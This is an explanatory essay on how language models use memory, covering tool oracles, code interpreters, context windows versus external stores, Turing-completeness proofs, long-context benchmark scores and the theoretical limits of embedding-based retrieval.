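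Being able to reread a file still greatly reduces how much a model has to remember. A model whose window can't hold a file of 17 million bits can compare it with a second file if it can reopen both, because it can go through them one bit at a time and remember only its place. A machine that does this by moving back and forth over two *n*-bit strings needs around 3*n* states instead of 2ⁿ, so for 17 million bits it needs 26 bits of memory instead of 17 million.

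Michael Rabin and Dana Scott proved in 1959 that being able to reread a read-only input doesn't let a finite-state machine recognise anything it couldn't in one pass. The number recording the machine's position in a file gets longer as the file does, so no fixed machine can handle every length. But a context window of a million tokens can hold a number with about five million digits, and no real file is long enough for this limit to matter.

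Tasks that produce large intermediate results are difficult in practice for a model with only read-only tools. Suppose a model has a read-only list of transfers between 10 million bank accounts, and a transfer goes through only if the sender has enough money. At 32 bits each, the balances take up 320 million bits, about 19 times what the context window holds. To decide whether a transfer goes through, the model needs the sender's current balance. That balance depends on which earlier transfers went through, which in turn depends on still earlier balances. The model would have to keep reconstructing these balances unless it had a writable table, where it could read the two balances involved in a transfer, update them and move on to the next one.

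### Tools as oracles

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a standard model of outside help called an oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of a certain kind in one step. Theorists ask what a machine can do with an oracle that it couldn't do alone.

Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande (2026) apply this to language models in *Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles*. In one result, the oracle answers only yes-or-no questions about a threshold, such as whether there is a delivery route shorter than a given distance. To find the length of the shortest route, the model queries the midpoint of the possible range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. Twenty queries are enough for a million possible lengths. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the steps between queries, so the oracle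 does all the difficult computation.

Tiwari and colleagues also prove that tool use is strictly more powerful, under similar limits on resources, than letting a transformer's number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that transformers with this extra depth can simulate any finite-state machine and tell whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard conjectures, an ordinary transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, can't do either in a single pass.

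A classical oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so it models a calculator or a read-only database well but a notebook poorly, because a notebook's `read` should return something different after a `write`. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) therefore defines a tool as an oracle with a memory, whose reply depends on both the command and the memory's current contents.

*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) reverses the roles, treating an ordinary algorithm as the machine and the language model as the oracle. It counts each call as one step for the algorithm and separately counts the tokens that pass between the two. Schuurmans's system fits this description at least as well, since a Python program ran the cycle and called the model once per pass.

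Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools let a model produce answers it would otherwise almost never produce. Their proof uses an oracle that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new question, and the same string if it gets that question again. A model without access to the oracle can only guess the string, and its chance of being right is 1 in 2^*m*, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for 256 bits.

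The proof is sound, but it concerns missing information, so it applies better to a database than to a code interpreter. An interpreter has no secret strings, and the model could in principle compute anything the interpreter computes from a problem by writing out every step.

### Code interpreters

Lin and Xu's second argument is that writing out every step soon becomes impractical. A program that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens to write. Describing the checks one by one would take at least 10 million tokens, enough to fill ten context windows of a million tokens each. They conclude that for any limit on tokens, some problems are small enough to solve with a program but too long to work through in text.

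The program is short only if the interpreter can access the data. In one example, a single line of Python solves a system of 1,000 equations. But the equations have a million coefficients, and typing those in would fill a million-token window before the model had written the line, so the interpreter needs to load them from a file.

An interpreter is itself a universal computer, within the limits of its machine's memory, so Cui and colleagues' warning about the software around a model applies to it. The model chooses which program to run, but the system would still be Turing complete if the model wrote the same command every time, telling the interpreter to load a program from a file and run it.

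Lin and Xu tested how much a model gains from this. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 maths problems, rewarding it for correct answers and letting it run Python. They then gave it 512 hard competition problems with 256 attempts at each. It solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 68.4% for the text-only model. 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model.

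On a single attempt, the model with Python scored 51.3% and the text-only model scored 35.9%. The text-only model seems to be Qwen3-8B without the extra training, so some of that gap may come from the training rather than Python. The result for 256 attempts is more convincing because earlier work, cited by Lin and Xu, found that this kind of training without tools mainly helps on a single attempt. With enough attempts, the untrained model caught up with the trained one and overtook it.

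Python helped even with problems that don't look like computing tasks. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how much each problem depended on standard computation. On the problems that depended on it least, the model with Python was still ahead by about 9%. One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. The model reduced the geometry to an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned the answer, 940.

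An interpreter can also use gigabytes of working memory during a call without any of it entering the context window. Whether it adds memory between calls depends on how the developer sets it up. If every call starts afresh, only the printed output remains, and that takes up tokens in the window. If the interpreter keeps its variables or files, the model can also use it as a writable store.

Lin and Xu argue informally that such a store lets a model run algorithms that need any number of writable memory cells, within a fixed limit on tokens. This is true if one program works through all the cells in a single call, but not if the model issues a separate command for each cell, as it would with Zubić and colleagues' tape. Lin and Xu's limit counts everything that passes between the model and its tools, and at ten tokens per command, a million cells would take 10 million tokens. A model with a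 million-token window could finish such a run only if the software cleared old commands and replies along the way.

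## Memory inside the context window compared with an external store

A model that runs an algorithm through tool calls has both an external store and its context window as memory. The window holds every earlier command and reply as text, which the model can read without a tool call.

### How attention reads the window

Transformers read their window through a mechanism called attention. For every token in the window, the model computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. To work out what comes next, it does the following:

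1. It compares the query of the latest token with the key of every token in the window, which gives each token a score for similarity.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to those weights and passes the mixture on to the next stage.

A large model does this many times for each token, in successive layers and in parallel "heads", each of which computes queries and keys in its own way.

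Suppose the agent from the earlier example recorded its finding about the cache 300,000 tokens ago, and that sentence is still in the context window. When the agent starts writing about the login test, the current query can match the sentence's keys, and the sentence then influences the next token, without anyone having to record where it was. The Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, contrasts this with a computer's main memory, which returns an item only when given its exact numerical address.

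Because attention weights add up to 1, the relevant passage in a long text can end up with little of the total. If the relevant token gets 22,000 times the weight of any other, it receives 96% of the total among 1,000 others, but only about 2% among a million. A model can compensate by scoring the relevant token higher, but it must learn this in training.

Attention also takes more computation as the text grows. The model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons per head. For a million tokens that is about 500 billion, and doubling the text quadruples that number.

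A model can add to its context window but can't change what is already there. If an account balance goes from 50 to 70, the model can write the new figure later in the window, but the old figure stays and matches a question about the balance just as well. The model then has to work out which figure is more recent. If the balance is stored in a file, the model can overwrite the 50 with 70.

| | Context window | External store |
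|---|---|---|
| Reading | all tokens at once | one command at a time |
| Finding an item | by similarity of content | by an address, such as a file name or a search query |
| Changing an item | add a newer version; the old one stays | overwrite or delete it |
| After the session | gone | still there |
| Text not in use | takes up space and costs money at every request | uses no tokens |
| Size | fixed maximum | extendable |

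Unused text in the context window adds to the cost of every request because the software resends the whole conversation each time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 for text cached from an earlier request. Even at the lower price, resending a full million-token window after each of an agent's next 500 tool calls would cost $100.

### Using a growing window as a tape

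A model can't overwrite the text in its context window, but that text can still serve as a Turing machine's tape as long as the window keeps growing. The model writes a log of the machine's steps and works out the tape's current contents from the log. Such intermediate text, written before the answer, is called chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine with *t* chain-of-thought tokens.

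Each token in the log records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To simulate the next step, the model has to find out which symbol is under the machine's head:

1. One attention head averages all the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. This gives the head's position on the tape, divided by the number of steps.
2. Another attention head looks for the most recent earlier step at which the machine was in the same position. Whatever the machine wrote then is what the cell holds now.
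3. The rest of the network looks up the rule for that state and symbol and outputs the next entry in the log.

The second of these needs an exact match between two numbers, whereas attention only measures similarity. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, the "layer-norm hash", turns a number *x* into the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1) and scales it to a length of 1. The similarity of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the numbers are equal, and less than 1 otherwise. The scaling also cancels the division by the number of steps, so the model can compare positions from different points in the log.

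The margin is small, though, and it shrinks as the numbers grow. The similarity is 0.997 for 3 and 4. For 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, it falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, which is far too little to distinguish it from 1 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the run's length.

How much the log adds depends on how long it may be compared with the input, which has *n* tokens:

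- With about log *n* steps, the model gains very little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem where so few steps would help.
- With about *n* steps, it can simulate any finite-state machine, which a transformer that answers immediately can't do under standard conjectures.
- With about *n*² steps, it can tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- If the number of steps can be any fixed power of *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, meaning those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

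For an input of 1,000 tokens, the first three come to roughly 10, 1,000 and a million tokens, ignoring constant factors. A million tokens would fill a current model's window, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of steps with a large transformer is probably intractable in practice.

The window has to hold the input and the entire log, so the length it needs depends on how long the computation runs and not on how much memory it uses. A computation that keeps updating the same 1,000 cells for 10 million steps would need a window of at least 10 million tokens, and 99.99% of the log would be out of date by the end.

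### A window that grows only with the memory needed

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed this waste by discarding old text. In their construction, the window is a queue that drops its oldest token and adds a new one at the end at each step. Each token holds the contents of one tape cell and the machine's state, so the window contains one copy of the tape and no history.

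The transformer is tiny, with one layer and one attention head. Attention selects the oldest token by its position rather than its content. That token gives the symbol to read, and the newest token gives the current state. The rest of the layer looks up the rule and produces the next token.

A queue only moves one way, which makes some steps slow. Suppose the queue holds the cells *a b c d* and the machine is on *a*. It changes *a* to *a′* and moves right, so *a* drops out, *a′* joins the end, and the queue becomes *b c d a′*. To move left, back to *a′*, the machine first has to copy *b*, *c* and *d* to the end one by one. With *s* cells on the tape, one step of the machine can take about *s* tokens, and a run of *t* steps can take about *t* × *s* tokens.

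Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate any transformer of this kind by keeping the last *s* tokens on its tape and using a similar amount of working space. Li and Wang conclude that a transformer of constant size with a window of length *s*(*n*) solves exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory *s*(*n*), up to constant factors, provided the window is at least as long as the input.

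Some problems need little memory but may take a very long time to solve. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program searching for a solution only has to keep track of a modest amount of information about the board, but the search may take exponentially many steps. In that case, Merrill and Sabharwal's log would need an exponentially long context window, while Li and Wang's queue would only need a window long enough to hold the program's working memory.

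Li and Wang also cite Ryan Williams's 2025 proof that any computation of *t* steps can be redone in memory of about √(*t* log *t*). For a trillion steps, that is around 6 million cells, ignoring constant factors, but the memory-saving version takes many more steps.

One such transformer can run any algorithm given in its prompt by simulating a universal machine. Li and Wang add that the prompt may not need to contain the algorithm, because the transformer could simulate a procedure that Leonid Levin published in 1973. This procedure runs all possible programs side by side until one solves the problem. It is as fast as the best program for the problem, apart from a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with each extra bit in the program's length, so for a program of 1,000 bits it would be about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Such a machine would be far too slow to use, so the argument is best read as a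 statement about expressivity.

Li and Wang's follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), avoids the queue's slowdown by replacing the single queue with many queues of increasing size. Cells near the machine's head sit in short queues, which rotate quickly, and cells further away sit in long ones, which the machine rarely uses. If *K* is the number of heads times the number of layers, simulating one step of a machine with *k* tapes takes on the order of *s*^(6*k*/*K*) tokens. For one tape with a million cells and *K* = 24, that is about 32 tokens instead of a million. Large models have a *K* in the thousands, which reduces the number to about 2 for any tape that could ever exist.

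In this construction, each token attends only to tokens at a few fixed distances behind it, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a window of a million tokens, that means about 20 comparisons per token. Universal computation therefore does not require comparing every token with every other one. Other purposes may still require it, because the construction arranges its data to be at the right distance when needed, while a fact in an ordinary document could be at any distance.

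### Leaving the window fixed and letting the text grow

Deployed models have a maximum window, so neither a growing log nor a growing queue fits them exactly. In their 2024 proof, Schuurmans and colleagues kept the window fixed and let the text outside it grow. The model receives a fixed system prompt and the first two symbols of a long string. The software adds the model's output to the end of the string, drops the first symbol and moves on to the next pair. The string works as a queue, so every part of it eventually reaches the model.

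A machine that works like this is called a Lag system, and the logician Hao Wang showed in 1963 that such systems are universal. Schuurmans and colleagues translated U(15,2), the small machine from the 2023 proof, into a Lag system with 262 symbols. This translation produced the 2,027 rules for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The system's power depends on how many symbols the model can output at each step. If it outputs only one, the string loses one symbol and gains one, so it never gets longer than the input, and the system's memory stays proportional to the input's length. To be universal, the system must sometimes output two symbols so that the string can grow. Cui and colleagues proved that a transformer with a window of two tokens can run the version that outputs one symbol at a time.

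Nearly all of the string is outside the window at any given moment, and the software has to store it and feed it back. The arrangement therefore looks more like an external store with one fixed rule of access than like a model working alone. Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided" because it makes no tool calls and no parsers rewrite its output, which is fair as a contrast with the 2023 system. As the paper acknowledges, this is also an unusual way to run a language model, because a model is trained to predict the token that directly follows the text it sees, and here the predicted token belongs at the far end of a much longer string.

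### Whether this makes transformers Turing complete

Several of these papers say in their titles or abstracts that transformers are Turing complete. Akhlaghpour (2023), in *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, examined sixteen papers on the subject and found the claims misleading. The October 2024 revision of the essay lists five papers that wrongly claim their model is Turing complete, eight whose models are Turing complete but differ from real transformers in essential ways, and three that make no such claim but invite the misreading. Some papers fall into more than one group.

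In the first version of the essay, from April 2023, Akhlaghpour wrote that it was easy to prove that transformers aren't Turing complete, because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this claim in a correction to the essay. The argument had assumed that every transformer has a built-in maximum window, but the same weights can in principle run on a text of any length. They may work badly on very long texts, but Akhlaghpour regards that as a separate matter of training and generalisation. Whether transformers are Turing complete is therefore an open question again, because the model can store information in its growing text.

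Cui and colleagues accept that changing the window usually leaves the number of weights the same, but they still count the window as a property of the model, because a model whose weights fit a longer window may not work reliably in it. They reviewed fourteen papers that prove or suggest universality and found that all fourteen let the window grow with the input or the computation. Only two, including Li and Wang's, keep the numerical precision constant. The other twelve, including Merrill and Sabharwal's, increase both the window and the precision. On this view, all fourteen describe a family of ever larger systems, so they show what resources a computation needs but not that any single system is universal.

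Akhlaghpour disagrees with Cui and colleagues about what counts as one model. Akhlaghpour defines it as the architecture and its weights. On this view, adding more tokens, or more digits to each number, is like adding memory to a laptop, although the number of digits must stay finite. Cui and colleagues define the model as the system a company runs, with a fixed context window and fixed precision, and anything unbounded has to come from the software that manages the context.

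Li and Wang's transformer is the hardest case to classify. Its weights never change, but its positional encoding, which tells attention how far back each token is, has to be set to the length of the queue. This setting is one number, about 20 bits for a window of a million tokens. Strictly speaking, each length needs a different transformer, so the result doesn't conflict with Qiao and colleagues' proof that no single finite-precision transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. But resetting one number by an explicit formula is much closer in spirit to plugging in a larger disk than to building a new machine.

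Real models are harder to extend than the theoretical ones. Qwen2.5's developers, for example, needed two extra techniques to lengthen its context window. Merrill and Sabharwal, as well as Li and Wang, also assume that attention can put its whole weight on the best match, so that a million irrelevant tokens don't dilute it. Real models only approximate this. Cui and colleagues list a 2026 proof for the softmax function, which real models use to compute attention weights, but the proof requires numbers of unlimited precision. Cui and colleagues' definition therefore seems more useful for deployed systems.

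Two products built on the same model can differ in computational power because their software handles text that overflows the context window differently. Cui and colleagues prove that if the software replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills, the system has only a fixed amount of memory, however many summaries it makes. Each summary has to fit in the window, so the system remains a finite-state machine. If the software keeps the overflow in a queue, the same model gets memory proportional to its input. With a read-write store, as in Schuurmans's 2023 proof, it has the full power of a Turing machine.

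### How accuracy changes as the window fills

Akhlaghpour set aside how well a transformer works on long texts, but anyone choosing between the context window and an external store needs to know. Developers often measure this with a test called MRCR. In its eight-needle version, a very long conversation contains eight identically worded requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, each followed by a different poem. The model then has to reproduce one of the poems, such as the sixth. This is hard for attention because all eight match the question equally well, so the model has to use their order too.

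Another test, GraphWalks, fills the context window with a list of links between points. In one version, the model must find the points it can reach from a given point in a certain number of steps. The score, out of 100, combines the share of the right points that the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Test | Model | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% (256,000 tokens) | 24.5% (1 million) |
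| MRCR, eight needles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9–93.0% (256,000) | 76.0–78.3% (1 million) |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, multi-step search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, multi-step search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

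The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 come from the website Aigazine, and those for the two GPT models come from OpenAI. The GraphWalks scores come from Agentpedia, which took them from Anthropic's report on its models. Every model in the table does worse on longer texts, but some drop much more than others.

Progress on MRCR has been fast but uneven. At a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 18.5%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored above 96%. But CodingFleet's 2026 comparison of long-context results put Opus 4.7 at 32.2%, less than half the score of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both models had a million-token window, so the size of the window is a poor guide to how well a model can use it.

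The best models can now find a passage in their context window almost as well as they can retrieve it from an external store. If everything a task needs fits in Astra's window, a developer has little reason to move it to a store just so that the model can find it again. A store is still useful because it can hold more than the window, lasts beyond the session, and lets the model correct what it wrote.

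Tasks that take several lookups in a row are harder. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on a simpler version of GraphWalks, where the model only has to name the points that link directly to a given one, but 79.4 on the multi-step search. Each step of the search depends on the links found in the step before, so if the model misses a point early on, it can miss others later. A program with the same links in a database would follow them without missing any.

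Context windows have also become longer, though most have grown little in the past year. The leading models are still limited to about a million tokens, and OpenAI limits Astra's input to 922,000 to leave room for the answer. A few specialised models have longer windows. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2 December 2026) describes a window of 4 million tokens, which by the earlier count could hold about 8 megabytes. Savant uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others, so the computation per token stays the same at any length. It starts to answer after 10 seconds with a million tokens and after 45 seconds with 4 million. With full attention, the longer input would need sixteen times as many comparisons as the shorter one.

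Savant scores 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of artificial tests that mostly involve finding and tracing items in long texts. It scores 68% on LongBench v2, which asks questions that require reasoning about long documents. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much harder reasoning is than retrieval for this model.

The window that a user gets may also be smaller than the one the model supports. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports complaints from people who pay for Google's Gemini. Google advertises a window of up to a million tokens, about 1,500 pages, on its Pro and Ultra plans, but these users said their chats lost track of earlier messages well before that limit. A handful of complaints don't show how common the problem is. But the software around the model controls what goes into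 the window, and a user who sees only the chat can't tell what the software has left out.

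## How a model names what it wants from the store

To use an item in an external store, a model has to write an address, such as a number, a file name or a search query. The address must fit in the context window, and the model needs some way to work out which address to write.

### Counting addresses

An address is a string of tokens, so with a vocabulary of *V* tokens, addresses of *k* tokens can distinguish *V* to the power *k* cells. A model whose window holds *W* tokens can't write an address longer than *W*, so it can't reach more than about *V* to the power *W* cells. If every cell has a fixed size, the model and its store together can hold only a limited amount of information, no matter how much storage the developer adds, so they are still, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine.

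Using long files doesn't avoid this. To read line 5,000 of a file, a model has to include 5,000 in its command, so the line number is part of the address.

No real store holds nearly enough items to reach the limit, though. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ addresses, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Three tokens are enough for a million billion items.

The programming language C has the same limit. A C program finds its data through pointers, which are numbers that give a location in memory, and on any given machine a pointer has a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits, a program can reach about 4 gigabytes, which became a problem once computers had more memory than that. With 64 bits, it can reach 18 billion gigabytes. A C program that keeps all its data in memory therefore isn't Turing complete, but this rarely matters to programmers. It matters more for the proofs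 about language models, because they are supposed to hold for one fixed controller and a tape of any length.

### Reaching cells without writing their addresses

Relative movement is one way around the limit. Zubić and colleagues' tape tool keeps track of the head's position itself, so the same few commands work on cell 5 and on cell 10⁶⁰. Cell 0 holds a marker that the controller can't overwrite, and `move_left` does nothing there, so the controller can always find the start again. But reaching a cell a million places away takes a million commands.

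The other way is to keep the address in the store, which programmers call indirection. Schuurmans's 2023 universal machine stores its position in the dictionary entry `i`. The model writes only `i+=1` or `i-=1`, and the software updates `i` and looks up the cell, so the position could have a billion digits without lengthening the prompt.

This depends on Python's integers, which can have any number of digits. With an ordinary 64-bit counter, the tape would have had at most 2⁶⁴ cells, and the proof would have failed.

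Avoiding the context window's limit also depends on the software following the stored address. If an agent's notes form a chain, each note ending with the name of the next, the agent has to read each name and copy it into its next command. Every name then passes through the window, so the limit applies again.

Relative movement and indirection suit an algorithm, because an algorithm specifies where to look next. An agent looking for a note from last week probably doesn't have its location, such as 4,000 cells to the left, and may have only a rough description of what the note was about.

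### Searching by meaning

Embedding search lets a model use a description as an address. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each document in the store into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. Training has adjusted this model so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors.
2. The software saves the vectors in an index.
3. The agent writes a query, such as "why does login sometimes fail?", and a query encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
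4. The software scores each document by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. If all vectors have length 1, the score is highest for vectors that point the same way.
5. It returns the *k* documents with the highest scores, and their text goes into the window.

This search could find the note "Login test fails only when cache is on" even if the agent no longer has the file's name. The scoring resembles attention, but attention computes many vectors for every token, while this kind of search compresses a whole document into one vector before any query is made.

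### Which documents can come back together

Using a single vector per document limits which sets of documents a search can return. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, so that documents are points on a circle and a query is a direction, and four documents lie at north, east, south and west. A query pointing north-east returns north and east as its top two, but no query returns north and south, because east or west always scores higher than one of them. East and west can't be returned together for the same reason, so only four of the six pairs are possible.

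Longer vectors allow more sets, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for any length. They require every set of *k* documents out of *n* to have a query that returns it with a clear gap: each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The argument then goes as follows:

- Take two different sets. The first contains some document *i* that the second lacks, and the second contains some document *j* that the first lacks.
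- The first set's query must score *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and the second set's query must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.
- Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
- In *d* dimensions (vectors of *d* numbers), a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power *d*. At most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* small balls fit inside the large one, so there can be no more sets than that.

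With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, embeddings must have at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair of documents, at least 425 to return every set of 100, and at least 3,296 to return every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000.

The figures for large sets are less informative than they look, because the required gap of 0.2 is too strict. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that in a large store, the gap for sets of *k* items can't exceed about 1/√*k*, whatever the embedding's dimension. For sets of 100, the limit is about 0.1, so no embedding could meet the requirement.

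Wang and colleagues prove that if no gap between scores is required, the necessary dimension is proportional to *k* and doesn't depend on the number of documents. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper gave a bound of this kind, and the current version acknowledges that the bound depends only on *k*. Five dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair from a store of any size, but the scores of wanted and unwanted documents may be almost equal. For 50,000 documents, the standard construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect reliably.

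Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) settled the case between these extremes in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*. To return every set of *k* documents with a gap close to the largest possible, an embedding needs a number of dimensions proportional to *k* × log(*n*/*k*). For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion therefore takes only about 50% more dimensions. This helps explain why vectors of about 1,000 numbers can serve stores with billions of items.

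Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without any text. They adjusted the vectors directly so that every pair of documents could be retrieved, and added documents until this failed. They reached 120 documents with 20 dimensions and 626 with 45. Extending the curve suggested a maximum of about 250 million documents for 4,096 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training objective, the sigmoid loss, and needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. The 250 million figure therefore seems to depend more on the training method than on the geometry.

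### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues turned their argument into a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing just under 50 things an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries all have the form "who likes quokkas?", and exactly two people fit each one. The right answers come from a group of 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so almost every pair is the answer to some query.

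The scores below are recall, the percentage of the correct documents that appear among the first 2 or first 100 results. The last column gives scores for a small version with only the 46 people.

| Method | First 2 | First 100 | First 2, small version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
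| BM25 (keywords) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The first three methods use one vector per document, and Promptriever was the best of the six single-vector models. The task itself is easy. When Weller and colleagues put all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries into Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window, the model answered every query correctly. Loading an entire store can therefore work better than searching it, if the store fits in the window.

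*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dimension limit can't be the whole explanation for these scores. Each query has two right answers, so five dimensions would be enough in principle, and the models have hundreds or thousands. The paper attributes much of the failure to unfamiliar material, since few ordinary documents are long lists of unrelated likes. Further training on LIMIT data raised single-vector models' recall in the first 10 results from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues reached only 2.8% with similar training, but they trained on likes that didn't appear in the test, which gives the model less help.

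The extra training made single-vector models lose more than 40% of their recall on MS MARCO, a separate standard search test, while multi-vector models lost only about 1%.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested the index separately from the query encoder. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. These vectors achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets. The query encoders they tested rarely exceeded 50% on the same indexes, and often scored below 25%, even though a good query vector usually existed.

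More training mostly taught the encoders to memorise. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions that often share few words with their answers, the larger model reached 98% recall on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task where a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but any learner that sees only averages over its training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than guessing. An algorithm that looks at individual examples solves the task quickly. The result shows that a good encoder can exist that ordinary training can't find, but not that real queries are this hard to learn.

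A growing store also makes search harder because each new irrelevant document could outscore the right answer, an effect that researchers call drowning. When S and colleagues added passages from a million-passage collection to a set of scientific documents, recall in the first 10 results fell by roughly 20% for single-vector search. An agent that saves everything could therefore lose access to older notes that are still in the store.

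*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that ready-made search models have trouble finding particular entities, and that a simple classifier can predict which ones.

### Keywords and multiple vectors

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores a document by which of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It effectively has one dimension for every word, so it does well on LIMIT. But it fails when the wording changes. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes in the documents of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding. An agent searching its own notes is partly protected against this because it can try several wordings, while the tests above allow only one.

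Multi-vector search keeps a vector for each token. To score a document, the software finds, for each query vector, the most similar vector in the document, then averages these similarities. In Wikum and colleagues' experiments, a multi-vector model trained on part of LIMIT found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries, compared with 6.8% for a single-vector model. Multi-vector search takes up more storage, since a note of 100 tokens needs about 100 vectors instead of one.

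In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that the advantage doesn't come only from training. Their queries combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "red or blue, and waterproof or insulated". They constructed a family of such queries where the single-vector dimension must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, even with no required gap, while the size of a multi-vector representation grows only as a fixed power of that number. This is consistent with the result that five dimensions are enough for pairs, because here a query can have a huge number of right answers.

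They also used such queries to build a shopping test with 50,000 products. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones before extra training and about twice as high after it.

A language model can also retrieve a document by writing its identifier, without comparing vectors. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) tests two such systems on LIMIT. It reports that they avoid the weakness of embedding search but have trouble when an identifier fits more than one document.

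### Knowing that there is something to look for

All of these methods start from a query, and the model needs a reason to write one. Suppose an agent maintains the software for an online shop. In March, it discovers that the billing tests send real invoices to customers if anyone runs them on the last day of the month. It saves a note that explains this and warns against running the tests that day. Later, the software that runs the agent clears its context window.

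On 30 April, a user asks the agent to run all the tests and fix whatever fails. The window contains this request, the list of tools and the date. A search for "billing tests" would return the warning, but nothing in the window suggests that running tests could be dangerous. The agent therefore runs them without searching, and customers receive invoices.

A better index would make no difference here. A second agent that never saved the warning would be just as likely to run the tests if its window on 30 April were identical to this agent's, because the model's next command depends only on its window. The note can affect what happens only if the agent issues a command that reads it, and the reason for issuing that command can't depend on the note.

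If the warning were still in the window, attention could match it to the request without any command. The problem doesn't arise in Schuurmans's machine either, because the software looks up the current cell on every cycle without the model having to request it. The universality proofs therefore don't show that a model will consult its store when it needs to.

One remedy is to make some reading automatic. Anthropic's standing instruction has the agent check the memory directory at the start of a task, and the file names serve as a table of contents. The agent can tell from a name like `billing-tests-send-real-invoices.txt` that a note is relevant, but probably not from `notes-march.txt`. It has to choose the name when it saves the note, before it knows when the note will be useful.

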